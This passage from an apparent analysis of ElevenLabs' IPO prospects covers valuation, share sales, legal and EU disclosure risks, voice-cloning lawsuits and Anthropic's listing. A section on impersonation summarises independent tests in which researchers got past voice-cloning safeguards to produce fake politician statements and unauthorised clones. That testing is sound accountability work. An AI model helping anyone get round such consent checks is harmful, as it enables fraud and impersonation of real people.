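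The calculation so far assumes the number of shares stays the same. But the company will give shares to staff and sell new ones, perhaps in the IPO, so the last column assumes 10% more shares after two years.

| Revenue multiple after two years | ARR needed | Yearly growth from $700 million | Yearly growth with 10% more shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $4.8 billion | 161% | 173% |
| 15 | $3.2 billion | 113% | 123% |
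| 20 | $2.4 billion | 84% | 93% |
| 30 | $1.6 billion | 50% | 58% |
| 40 | $1.2 billion | 30% | 37% |
| 47 | $1.0 billion | 20% | 26% |

ElevenLabs grew faster than 84% a year in 2026, when its ARR doubled from $350 million to $700 million in about eleven months. But based on the reported figures, growth has slowed since the summer to roughly 45% to 60% a year. If ARR has already reached $780 million to $880 million when the investor buys at the end of March, the required growth at 20 times ARR falls to between 64% and 75%. That is well below the pace for 2026 as a whole but still above the pace since the summer.

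Based on the reported figures, ElevenLabs added about $45 million of ARR a month in the first half of 2026 and about $20 million a month after that. Two more years at the slower rate would take ARR from $700 million to about $1.2 billion, while the faster rate would take it to about $1.8 billion. The investor would then earn 20% a year only if the share price valued the company at about 40 times ARR in the slower case, or 27 times in the faster one. A buyer at this price is therefore betting that the monthly increases will get bigger or that investors will keep paying high multiples.

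The same arithmetic affects the date of a listing. Companies dislike listing below their last private price, because it disappoints staff and recent investors and suggests the business has declined. At 20 times ARR, ElevenLabs would need $1.65 billion of ARR just to be worth $33 billion. It would reach that in August 2028 if it added $45 million of ARR a month, or in November 2030 if it added $20 million a month.

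Late investors sometimes protect themselves against a low IPO price. When the payments company Square listed in 2015 at $9 a share, investors who had paid about $15 the year before received extra shares under a clause in their contract, which diluted the other shareholders. Whether ElevenLabs' investors have such a clause is unknown, but the company would have to disclose it in a prospectus. Staniszewski could avoid much of this problem by accepting a lower price in 2027. If he is selling new shares, that would dilute existing holders more, but raising $500 million at a valuation of $22 billion instead of $33 billion would reduce their combined stake by less than one additional percentage point.

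### Fund managers that also buy listed shares

Venture capital firms led ElevenLabs' earlier deals. They usually buy shares in private companies, then sell them or pass them on to their own investors after a listing. Wellington and T. Rowe Price mostly manage funds that own listed shares, so they can buy more in an IPO and keep them for years.

That would help on the roadshow, because banks like to start with a few large orders from respected investors, which encourage others. A fund manager who has followed the company since 2026 can also judge the prospectus more quickly than one who first meets Staniszewski that week. ElevenLabs described the two as long-term investors "with the experience our next stage of growth requires". Such investors also tend to ask for regular figures like those listed companies produce, which would give the finance team some practice.

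Their arrival could also give outsiders more information. American mutual funds must regularly publish what they own and what they think it is worth, including shares in private companies. If either manager has put ElevenLabs shares in such a fund, its filings will show whether it raises or lowers their value between deals. These funds can hold no more than 15% of their assets in investments that are hard to sell, because their investors can ask for their money back any day. This gives their managers a reason to want a listing eventually.

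None of this commits either firm to buy in an IPO, and both could sell once any lock-up ended. Wellington's role in the September price also calls for some caution, because it already owned shares. ElevenLabs announced in May that Wellington had bought into the Series D, so when Wellington agreed to pay twice as much in September, its earlier stake doubled in value on paper. An investor with no shares would not have had that reason to accept a high price. The price may still have been right, and Wellington was risking real money on it. The two lead investors in the 2025 tender also already owned shares, so they had the same reason to accept a high price.

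### The Scaleup Europe Fund

In mid-September 2026, during the tender, Bloomberg reported that the Scaleup Europe Fund was in talks to invest in ElevenLabs. EQT manages the fund, which is meant to help large European start-ups raise money without turning to American investors. The European Commission put in €1 billion. The fund's target size is €5 billion, though EQT (2026) said when it became manager that the final size would depend on fundraising.

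According to the report, ElevenLabs wanted more than $500 million in that round. The unnamed sources said a deal might not happen. EQT and ElevenLabs declined to comment. Two weeks later, ElevenLabs named EQT as a first-time investor in the tender but did not mention the fund. EQT invests through many funds, so it may have used a different one.

The tender was smaller than the round Bloomberg had described and brought in no new money, so it was a different deal. Still, the fund could have bought existing shares. In its first deal, for the Finnish satellite company Iceye, only €450 million of the €1 billion round was new money, according to EQT (2026).

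By early December neither ElevenLabs nor the fund had announced an investment. The most likely explanation is that the September talks and the $33 billion talks in November concern the same round, and that ElevenLabs completed the tender first so that it could start from a higher price. If so, the delay will have made the round much more expensive for the publicly backed fund. At $1.15 to the euro, €200 million would buy about 1% of the company at a valuation of $22 billion and 0.7% at $33 billion.

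### How long private deals can replace a listing

ElevenLabs has good reasons to wait. It can raise hundreds of millions of dollars from investors who want to invest more, and its staff have been able to sell shares about every six months. It does not have to show rivals its profit margins or explain a weak quarter to the public. Employees can also ignore a bad week for technology shares, which might wipe out a large part of their savings if the company were listed.

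ElevenLabs probably won't need to go public soon to raise money. A $500 million round in early 2027 would equal about eight months of its current annual recurring revenue, and if the company is still profitable, it may not need that round at all. But if it decides to train much larger models, its computing costs could outgrow what private investors are willing to fund.

Selling shares is a bigger problem. The September tender covered about 1.4% of the company by value, which is a lot of money for employees but very little for the early investors. A venture firm with a 5% stake would own shares worth $1.1 billion, nearly four times the whole tender, and would struggle to sell them without an IPO or a takeover. Venture funds typically last about ten years, sometimes with a few years' extension, so a fund that backed ElevenLabs at its start in 2022 would want its money back by the early 2030s.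 These investors could accept a listing in 2029 but would probably become impatient if it slipped far beyond that.

Staff depend on the company and its investors to arrange each sale, so someone who needs a deposit for a house has to wait for the next one and may not qualify. The published valuation has risen with each new deal so far, which makes buyers easy to find. If growth slowed sharply, investors might offer less or stay away, just when employees most wanted to sell. If the company were listed, employees could still sell their shares on the exchange, though at a lower price.

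The valuation also rests on few trades. The buyers in September were the investors who found ElevenLabs most attractive at that price. Investors who thought it too expensive did not take part. In a public market, they could sell the shares short, which means borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

Those buyers may have seen detailed figures in private, but the public saw few. In July, The Next Web's *ElevenLabs in talks for tender offer at $22bn valuation, doubling February mark* (2026) noted that Bloomberg's sources had not said what revenue the price was based on. ElevenLabs has since published some measures of growth but no accounts for the group.

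The public can already own a little of ElevenLabs indirectly through Robinhood Ventures Fund I, which trades on the New York Stock Exchange. The fund bought almost exactly $20 million of new Series D shares on 12 March (Robinhood, 2026). It has no minimum investment, and ElevenLabs promoted it to its users as a way to invest in the company. At September's price, the stake would be worth about $40 million.

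The fund is far from a substitute for a listing. It held nine companies when it announced the purchase, including Stripe, Revolut and Databricks, so its share price is a poor measure of any one company's value. After a weak debut in March, the price had rebounded 30% by early April (Weiss, 2026, *Robinhood Ventures has rebounded 30% since its lackluster debut*), while ElevenLabs' valuation stayed at $11 billion. *Investment Thesis ElevenLabs* (Robinhood Ventures, 2026) praises the company's technology, sales and growing market but gives the fund's shareholders no figures for revenue, profit or valuation, which a prospectus would have to include.

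American law also generally requires a company with more than $10 million in assets to start publishing reports once 2,000 investors, or 500 who are neither wealthy nor professional investors, directly hold a class of its shares. Employees who received their shares as pay do not count, and a fund normally counts as one holder however many people own it. ElevenLabs could let thousands more people invest through funds and still stay private, so this rule is unlikely to determine when it lists.

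## Voice cloning, disclosure rules and lawsuits

Investors in a private deal can question ElevenLabs about its lawsuits and negotiate a clause that compensates them if the company loses. Most buyers in an IPO have only the prospectus, so American law requires it to describe the material risks of owning the shares, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. ElevenLabs would have more to describe than most software companies because its software imitates people.

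### How a legal problem becomes a risk factor

The company's lawyers would list what might go wrong and decide where to disclose each item. A material lawsuit goes under legal proceedings, with the court, the parties and what the plaintiffs want. If the company will probably lose and can estimate the cost, it must also record that cost in its accounts. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in a note to the accounts. The risk factors section covers these lawsuits again, along with problems nobody has sued over yet, such as fraud a customer might commit with a cloned voice.

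Warning investors about a possible harm gives a company little protection from lawsuits if it knows the harm has already happened. In 2023 a federal appeals court let Facebook shareholders sue over a warning that outsiders might misuse users' data, because the company allegedly knew that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, already had. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and then dropped the case without deciding it. Facebook's warning was in an annual report, but a prospectus can mislead in the same way. ElevenLabs would risk a similar lawsuit if its prospectus said only that people "may" misuse its voices, because some already have.

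If a company leaves a required material fact out of its registration statement, investors who bought the shares can sue under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 without proving that anyone meant to mislead them. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the filing and the banks. The company has almost no defence, but directors and banks can escape liability by proving that they investigated properly, which is why banks ask so many questions before a listing.

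Suppose Quill, the invented company from earlier, sells a million shares at $12 without mentioning a serious lawsuit, and the price falls to $9 when investors learn of it. The buyers could claim up to $3 a share, or $3 million. Quill would owe less if it proved that part of the fall had another cause, such as a bad week for all technology shares. The same 25% fall after a $2.2 billion IPO would allow claims of up to $550 million, possibly far more than the lawsuit would cost.

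British law also lets investors claim compensation, but there a company can defend itself by showing that it made proper enquiries and reasonably believed the prospectus was complete.

### Impersonation and cloning checks

The best-known misuse of ElevenLabs' software came in January 2024, when voters received automated calls two days before the New Hampshire primary. An imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. ElevenLabs banned the account responsible, according to Fortune's *AI firm ElevenLabs bans account for Biden audio deepfake* (2024). ElevenLabs' own detection tool rated a cleaned-up copy of the call an 84% match with the company's technology. The company had 40 staff at the time, and Staniszewski said five of them worked on content moderation.

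The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million, and a phone company that carried them agreed to pay $1 million. ElevenLabs paid nothing. But Sacra's *ElevenLabs risk of platform bans* notes that the FCC also ruled that AI voices count as artificial voices under the law on automated calls. People who receive such calls without agreeing to them can claim $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller knowingly broke the law.

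That ruling affects honest customers too. If an insurer's voice agent called 100,000 people without valid consent, the insurer could owe them $50 million. Those people would probably sue the insurer first, but the insurer might try to recover some of the money from ElevenLabs. Sacra adds that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, has considered whether a platform is liable when it knows that people are using its tools for impersonation.

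Some misuse does not involve cloning. In late 2024 the security company Recorded Future (2024) described Operation Undercut, a Russian influence campaign. Its videos attacked Ukrainian politicians and "very likely" had AI voiceovers, according to ARPU's *AI Voice Generation Used in Russian Influence Campaign*, a summary of a TechCrunch article. The researchers checked the audio with ElevenLabs' detection tool. Asking for a speaker's consent would do little to stop videos like these, because a narrator's voice does not have to be a particular person's.

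Two independent groups have tested the cloning safeguards. In *Attack of the Voice Clones* (2024), the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported that it tried to make six tools produce false statements in the voices of eight politicians and succeeded in 193 of 240 attempts. The group found that ElevenLabs' tool was the only one to recognise and block American and British politicians, but did not block leading politicians from the EU.

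The second test concerned ordinary people. In March 2025, researchers at Consumer Reports, using existing recordings of a colleague, concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four of six products lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. ElevenLabs and three others only required users to tick a box confirming that they had the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* points out that the sample was small and that some of the information came from the companies themselves. Still, one successful clone shows that a product does not always check for consent.

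ElevenLabs replied that it screened customers, blocked the voices of hundreds of public figures and attached signed records of origin to its audio, according to Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me*. It also mentioned a voice check. According to an older ElevenLabs safety page, this check ensures that users of its high-fidelity cloning tool can clone only their own voice. The Consumer Reports result probably concerns the company's quicker tool, which needs only about 30 seconds of audio.

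The company still appears to treat the two tools differently. In late November 2026, ElevenLabs' *Safety* page listed technical verification for the professional tool but not for the quicker one. The company also said it blocked celebrities' and other high-risk voices, vetted customers at sign-up and monitored use with software and human reviewers. These measures probably protect celebrities better than private individuals, whose voices are not on a blocked list.

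Scammers often imitate private people. In April 2026, Senator Maggie Hassan asked ElevenLabs and three other companies what they were doing about scams, citing an FBI figure of $893 million in losses to AI-related scams in 2025 (Joint Economic Committee, *Senator Hassan Presses Leading AI Voice Cloning Companies to Prevent Exploitation*, 2026). That total covers every kind of AI scam and does not separate out those that used cloned voices or ElevenLabs. Hassan asked whether the companies require live audio to verify a speaker, according to Biometric Update's *AI voice fraud draws new congressional scrutiny*.

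After someone misuses a voice, ElevenLabs can trace the audio to the account that made it, and anyone can check a clip with its free detection tool. The tool detects only ElevenLabs' own output, and the company does not give error rates on its safety page. Even a low error rate would matter if a bank used the tool to check a million calls, of which 1,000 contained ElevenLabs speech. If the tool caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, it would find 900 synthetic calls and flag almost 10,000 real customers.

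These two tests are 21 and 31 months old, and nobody outside the company has published a comparable test of the current safeguards. An independent audit before an IPO would help ElevenLabs as well as investors, because the banks will want evidence that the risk factors are accurate.

### Article 50 and the December deadline

In the EU, ElevenLabs has disclosure duties even when nobody misuses its software. Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, imposes four duties (DLA Piper, 2026). Two apply to providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and two to deployers, which use them. The dates below come from Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026).

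| Duty | Who must meet it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Make sure people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 |
| Mark synthetic audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones |
| Tell people about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |
| Label deepfakes and some AI-written text | Deployer | 2 August 2026 |

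The December date comes from an amendment that EU governments approved in July, which gave systems already on the market four extra months (Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026)). Companies do not have to mark audio that was in circulation before August, though the European Commission recommends doing so where feasible, according to Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

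ElevenLabs' core product falls under the marking rule, as Dina pointed out in September. The extra months would cover its older speech models, but any system it first put on the market on or after 2 August had to comply immediately.

The two main ways to mark audio are to attach metadata to the file, as a signed record of where the audio came from, and to put a watermark in the sound that software can detect but people cannot hear. A phone call carries the sound without the file, so metadata is little use to someone talking to a voice agent. A watermark has to survive whatever the phone network does to the audio. *Inside Voices*, a blog post from the business phone provider Pure IP, describes this as the hard part.

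The EU's voluntary code of practice requires both a watermark and signed metadata, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). The Commission's guidelines would accept a single technique that is effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, but the Commission has not found one. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* concludes that companies need several layers of marking.

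ElevenLabs had not signed the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* by 18 November, when the Commission (2026) last updated its list of signatories. The 103 organisations that had signed the section for providers included OpenAI, Google, Synthesia and Resemble AI, a direct rival in voice cloning. Companies that sign can rely on the code to show that they comply. Those that do not must prove that their own measures are adequate, and national authorities will assess them individually, according to the Commission.

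In late November, ElevenLabs' safety page listed the C2PA metadata standard and the detection tool but did not mention a watermark or Article 50. This is not evidence of a breach, because the company may have a watermark that it does not advertise, or may have added one just before the deadline. But the omission makes compliance harder for customers to judge. Synthesia's *What does the EU AI Act Article 50 mean* explains which marks the company adds automatically and which duties remain with customers. A bank using ElevenLabs' agents would want the same explanation, as would lawyers drafting a prospectus.

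### If callers come to expect AI

At the Bloomberg event in November, Staniszewski predicted that within three to five years people in business settings would assume they were talking to AI. People now assume they are talking to a human unless something proves otherwise, he said, and "in the future I think it will be the opposite", Dina reported. That would put the change between late 2029 and late 2031, after the earliest dates ElevenLabs might list.

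He sells voice agents, so he has a commercial interest in predicting that there will be many. But the prediction is plausible for routine calls, since a voice agent already costs much less per minute than a call-centre worker.

Under Article 50, companies do not have to tell people that they are dealing with AI if this is obvious, according to a summary of the rules by FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. If nearly every caller expected AI, ElevenLabs' customers could argue that they no longer needed to announce it at the start of a call.

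One weakness of that argument is that callers who expect AI still may not know whether a particular voice is AI, and someone who rings a bank about a dead parent's account may badly want to know. The announcements also help callers recognise humans, because if every AI agent identifies itself, a caller who hears no announcement can infer that a person has answered. Without the announcements, callers would have to guess, and companies that still employed people would need some way to prove that a person was speaking.

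The marking rule has no exception for obvious cases, so ElevenLabs would still have to mark its audio. The change Staniszewski describes also wouldn't do much to prevent impersonation, because a grandparent who expects an insurer to use AI may still trust a call that sounds like a grandchild. ElevenLabs should therefore plan to pay for disclosure and marking for years after any listing.

### Lawsuits over voices and music

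Two audiobook narrators sued ElevenLabs in Delaware in August 2024. They said it had cloned their voices without consent or payment and let customers use the clones, "Bella" and "Adam", for free (Pappas, 2024, *Actors Say AI Co. ElevenLabs Cloned Their Voices*). The parties settled a year later on confidential terms, without a ruling.

The pending case in Illinois, which Loevy & Loevy filed on 11 May, is broader because it covers the voices in the training data as well as those that customers can select. The seven plaintiffs are journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators. They rely mainly on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, which requires companies to give written notice and obtain a written release before collecting a voiceprint, a set of measurements that identifies a person by voice. They want damages for themselves and others in the same position, and a court order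 requiring ElevenLabs to destroy the models or retrain them without the disputed recordings.

The narrators suing ElevenLabs first have to show that it used their recordings, and so far they can only infer this. They argue that a model this good needs many hours of clear speech by single speakers, that their own work fits this description and was publicly available, and that ElevenLabs has never said where its training audio came from. That makes the allegation plausible, but much the same could be said of thousands of other narrators, whereas the company's records would settle the question.

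The next dispute is over whether training creates voiceprints. Staniszewski has described a voice in ElevenLabs' system as a set of numerical characteristics, which is close to the plaintiffs' account. The company could reply that numbers describing how a voice sounds do not necessarily identify its owner. In another voiceprint case, *Delgado v. Meta Platforms*, a federal court in California rejected Meta's attempt to end the case before trial. Barnes & Thornburg's *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create* concludes that a company can face this risk even if it never uses voice data to identify anyone.

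ElevenLabs might also argue that it trained its models outside Illinois, where the state's law does not apply. The plaintiffs answer that they made the recordings in Illinois and that the platforms showed this publicly.

The same plaintiffs have sued Google, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and several other companies, according to Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI*. By August, Google and Meta had asked judges to dismiss the suits against them (MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026)). Rulings in those cases would not bind the judge in ElevenLabs' case, but they could be the first indication of whether courts will accept the plaintiffs' legal theory.

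Federal copyright law gives voice actors less help because it protects a recording but not the sound of the speaker's voice. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two actors sued another voice company. In July 2025, a New York judge rejected their copyright claims over software output that imitated their voices, but let them rewrite their claims about training and allowed some of their claims under New York law to proceed. Crowell & Moring's *Fundamental Copyright Principles Underscored in AI Context* (2025) concludes that state laws matter more in such cases.

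The voice actors suing Lovo may never get a final ruling. Lovo filed for bankruptcy and the judge paused the case in May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026). Lovo reported assets of only $245,224. ElevenLabs is a more attractive company to sue because a plaintiff who wins can expect to be paid.

State laws on imitation vary. Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024 protects a person's voice and also applies to companies that supply a tool whose main purpose is to imitate people without permission. ElevenLabs could argue that its tools are mainly for lawful narration and phone calls. In November 2026, Elvis Presley Enterprises accused the AI music company Suno of breaking this law (So, 2026, *Elvis Presley Enterprises claims Suno violated Tennessee’s ELVIS Act*). Elvis Presley Enterprises and the owners of Eminem's music rights,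 who sued separately, want hundreds of millions of dollars in statutory damages (Law360, *Suno Accused Of 'Breathtaking' Elvis, Eminem IP Infringement*).

US federal law gives people no general right to their own voices. A Senate bill, the NO FAKES Act, would let them sue over unauthorised AI copies of their voices. VoxBooster's *Voice Cloning Lawsuit 2026* still described it as a bill in mid-2026. If Congress does not pass it before the new Congress begins in January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

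ElevenLabs has responded to many of these claims by buying permission to use music and voices. It launched its music model in August 2025, saying it had trained the model on licensed data, and announced deals with Merlin, which negotiates for independent record labels, and the music publisher Kobalt. Three months later it opened the Iconic Marketplace, where customers can ask to use famous voices. The rights holders, who include Michael Caine, Matthew McConaughey and the estates of Maya Angelou and Alan Turing, must approve each commercial use of their voices.

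Licensing makes a dispute like Suno's less likely, but it does not resolve the Illinois plaintiffs' claims, because ElevenLabs has not made the same public promise about the data used to train its speech models. The plaintiffs also cite the marketplace, arguing that if ElevenLabs could ask Caine for permission, it could have asked them. Narrators have a financial reason to pursue the case. They charge $250 to $400 for each finished hour of an audiobook, according to the complaint, compared with $4.80 for ElevenLabs' best model.

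### Which costs can be estimated

ElevenLabs already pays voice owners and musicians, so these payments are the easiest cost to estimate. They totaled about $33 million by the summer of 2026, which equals roughly 6% of this year's estimated revenue, though the company made them over several years.

The maximum fine under Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. For ElevenLabs, both amounts are now about $17 million. If its ARR grew 60% a year, its revenue would reach $1.43 billion in 2028 and the maximum fine would be about $43 million.

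Total damages in Illinois depend on the number of people in the class. State law sets damages at $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. The plaintiffs say that ElevenLabs broke five provisions and that each person can claim for every one, which a court might not accept. Damages could therefore range from $1,000 a person for one negligent violation to $25,000 for five reckless or intentional ones.

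The complaint alleges that the models were trained on the voices of hundreds of thousands of speakers, but only those with a claim under Illinois law would count toward damages. If there were 300,000 speakers, a third of them American and spread across the states in line with population, about 3,700 would be from Illinois, and the damages would be between $3.7 million and $93 million. If all 300,000 were American, the upper figure would be about $280 million. ElevenLabs could probably pay even that, since it raised $550 million this year, but a payment that large would matter to investors.

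The cost of an order to retrain the models is much harder to estimate. The computing bill might be manageable, but nobody outside ElevenLabs knows whether it has enough recordings it clearly has permission to use to build a speech model as good as the present one. Nearly all its products depend on those models. If ElevenLabs had to withdraw the models for three months, it would lose about $175 million of revenue at its current rate, and some customers would not come back. A court might order something much narrower, or the plaintiffs might drop the demand in a settlement.

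The cost of a future fraud is also impossible to estimate. If someone used a cloned voice to empty a bank customer's account, ElevenLabs might pay nothing in court and still have several banks cancel their contracts. Insurance could cover some claims but would not replace the lost contracts.

The Illinois case could still be open when ElevenLabs wants to publish a prospectus. The company could list anyway and describe the case in detail, as many companies do. But if it settled beforehand, it would not have to explain to new investors why a court might order it to destroy its main product. The plaintiffs could ask for more money as the listing approached.

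## How the market for AI shares could change the timing

Even if ElevenLabs settles its lawsuits and finishes its accounts on schedule, investors may not want to buy its shares when it is ready to list. Excluding shell companies, more than 300 companies held IPOs in the United States in 2021, but fewer than 40 did in 2022, after share prices had fallen.

Companies list in clusters partly because bankers price a newcomer by comparing it with similar companies that already trade. If Quill, the invented company with an ARR of $12 million, most resembles a listed company that trades at 15 times ARR, that suggests a valuation of $180 million. Banks usually apply a discount, say 15%, to attract investors to an unfamiliar share, so Quill's 10 million shares would sell for about $15.30 each. If the listed company's shares then fell by 30%, the same calculation would give $10.71, although nothing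 about Quill had changed. Quill's last private investor paid $12 a share, so its founders would probably wait.

Investors also have limited money for any one sector. A manager who keeps at most a tenth of a fund in AI companies may have to sell shares in one to buy shares in another. A few successful listings encourage more companies to list, because bankers can use the recent share prices to value them, but if too many follow, they compete for the same buyers.

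### Anthropic's IPO

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its IPO was the largest on record, ahead of the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). News reports gave different totals for the money raised because Anthropic sold shares in three parts, all at $83.

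| Part | Shares | Amount | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base offering | 980 million | $81.3 billion | $81.3 billion |
| Private sale to seven technology companies | 313 million | $26.0 billion | $107.3 billion |
| Extra shares that the banks had an option to buy | 147 million | $12.2 billion | $119.5 billion |

The figure for the base offering comes from Anthropic's pricing announcement (2026), and IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) explains that the $107.3 billion is that figure plus the private sale. The final total comes from Anthropic's closing announcement (2026). About $2 billion of that total went to existing shareholders and the rest to the company. The buyers in the private sale included Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

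Demand for Anthropic's shares was strong. The company priced them above its $70 to $78 range, as reported in NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), and enlarged the offering by about 19%, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026). The wider market was weak, with American share indexes hitting seven-month lows on the first day of trading, according to *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026).

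The first-day prices below come from The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), and the 24 November close comes from Faridi's *Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (2026). The last two are from *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 快科技.

| Date | Share price | Compared with $83 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | 34% above |
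| 19 November, close | $97.17 | 17% above |
| 24 November, close | $81.91 | 1% below |
| 25 November, low | $73.85 | 11% below |
| 3 December, close | $121.04 | 46% above |

On 4 December the shares were still about 45% above the offer price. Someone who bought at the first trade was down a third by the following Wednesday and up 9% eight days later.

Inquisitr's *Anthropic shares drop below $83 IPO price in 13% sell-off* (2026) noted at the time that nobody had a clear explanation for the fall on 24 November. The small number of shares available contributed to the swings. The IPO sold about 6% of the company to the public, and 快科技 counts about 2.3 billion shares traded by 3 December, so each available share changed hands about twice on average in ten trading days. With so few shares for sale, a moderate number of eager buyers or sellers can move the price sharply. ElevenLabs would have the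 same problem if it sold a tenth of its shares.

The banks' option to buy extra shares from the company may have mattered too. Banks usually sell more shares than the base offering contains. If the price falls, they buy the extra shares back on the exchange, which supports the price, and if it rises, they buy them from the company at the offer price. Anthropic's banks had bought all 147 million extra shares from the company by 20 November, so they probably had few left to buy back on the exchange when the price dropped below $83 four days later.

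Analysts at Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush stayed positive as Anthropic's shares fell, while another analyst called the drop "the real price discovery" (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). None of the three brokers was among the 22 banks that sold the IPO, so they had no offering of their own to defend. Canaccord's price target was $135.

### What Anthropic's shares can show about ElevenLabs

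Investors widely saw Anthropic's listing as a proxy for AI shares in general, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Post-Debut Stumble Delivers Reality Check for AI Trade* (2026). Moadel's *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (2026) reported that shares of CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8% alongside Anthropic's on 24 November. One day is thin evidence, but if ElevenLabs had been listed, its shares would probably have fallen too. Anthropic's offering also showed that large investors will buy a new AI share while the wider market is falling.

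Anthropic's share price is a poor guide to what investors would pay for ElevenLabs. At $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about 68 times as much as ElevenLabs was in September. Many fund managers could hardly avoid having an opinion on a company that size, but they could ignore ElevenLabs without having to explain why. Anthropic also spends far more on computing. It lost $42 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO* (Tangermann, 2026), although a loss of that kind can include non-cash accounting charges.

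A rise in Anthropic's shares could even hurt ElevenLabs if it happened because businesses were buying complete agents from the large AI developers, since investors would then have reason to doubt a specialist that sells only voice. If Anthropic's shares fell because the industry had built too many data centres, computing would get cheaper, which would lower ElevenLabs' costs, but ElevenLabs' share price would suffer too.

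The Straits Times put Anthropic's value at the end of the first day at about $1.75 trillion, while Tangermann put it at over $1.3 trillion at nearly the same share price. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares and the lower one about 13.4 billion. The difference is probably shares that staff and others have a right to receive but do not hold yet. Private valuations like ElevenLabs' $22 billion usually include such shares, so comparing them with the lower figure would understate Anthropic's relative value by about a quarter.

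### Listed companies that sell speech software

Few listed companies resemble ElevenLabs closely. SoundHound, an American company, sells voice assistants to carmakers, restaurants and call centres. MiniMax, a Chinese developer listed in Hong Kong, sells speech models but also makes video and language models. When it listed, most of its revenue came from consumer apps. Nuance was the largest listed speech company until Microsoft agreed to buy it in 2021. The table gives approximate revenue multiples at particular moments. It uses recognised revenue for every company except ElevenLabs, and scales up nine months of MiniMax's revenue to a year.

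| Company | Date | Value | Yearly revenue | Revenue multiple (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuance | Takeover price, April 2021 | $19.7 billion, including debt | $1.48 billion | 13 |
| SoundHound | End of 2023 | $0.5 billion | $46 million | 12 |
| SoundHound | End of 2024 | $7.8 billion | $85 million | 92 |
| MiniMax | IPO price, January 2026 | $6.5 billion | $71 million | 92 |
| ElevenLabs | Tender offer, September 2026 | $22 billion | $600 million (ARR) | 37 |

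SoundHound's multiple rose almost eightfold in a year when its revenue less than doubled. The company went public in April 2022 by merging with a listed shell company whose shares were originally sold at $10. SoundHound's shares ended that year at $1.77 and were close to $20 two years later. In February 2025, they fell 28% in a day after a filing showed that Nvidia had sold its small stake. Nvidia also owns shares in ElevenLabs, and selling them after a listing could have a similar effect even if nothing had gone wrong at the company.

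MiniMax's shares more than doubled on their first day, which took its multiple to about 190. Zhipu, another Chinese developer of language models, had listed on the same Hong Kong exchange the day before and risen only 13%. Because the listings were so close together, market sentiment cannot explain the gap. Either investors liked MiniMax better, or its banks had set the price too low.

Bankers pricing ElevenLabs would use multiples from the week of the sale, and these older ones mainly show how wide the range can be. Small companies with little revenue reach the highest multiples most easily, because investors are paying for possible future revenue. Nuance is closer to ElevenLabs in size, but it was growing slowly, so its multiple of 13 is a conservative guide. ElevenLabs is already worth more than Microsoft paid for Nuance, with less than half of Nuance's revenue.

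### What OpenAI, Cohere and Perplexity plan

OpenAI submitted a confidential draft for an IPO in June 2026 and has since put the listing off. Late that month it was reportedly considering 2027 because Sam Altman, its chief executive, was holding out for a $1 trillion valuation (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). In September, Altman ruled out 2026 and gave a different reason, calling it an "ill-advised moment" and saying the company had work to do on safety (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*). Garfinkle (2026) stressed in a second Fortune article, *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, that the markets were not to blame.

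By December, OpenAI had cut its private fundraising target, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It had wanted $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but lowered this to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion after investors showed less interest than it expected. The new valuation was still above the one it reportedly wanted in June, so investors had not turned against the company. But Anthropic had just enlarged a far bigger sale of shares to the public, which suggests that private money is not always easier to raise.

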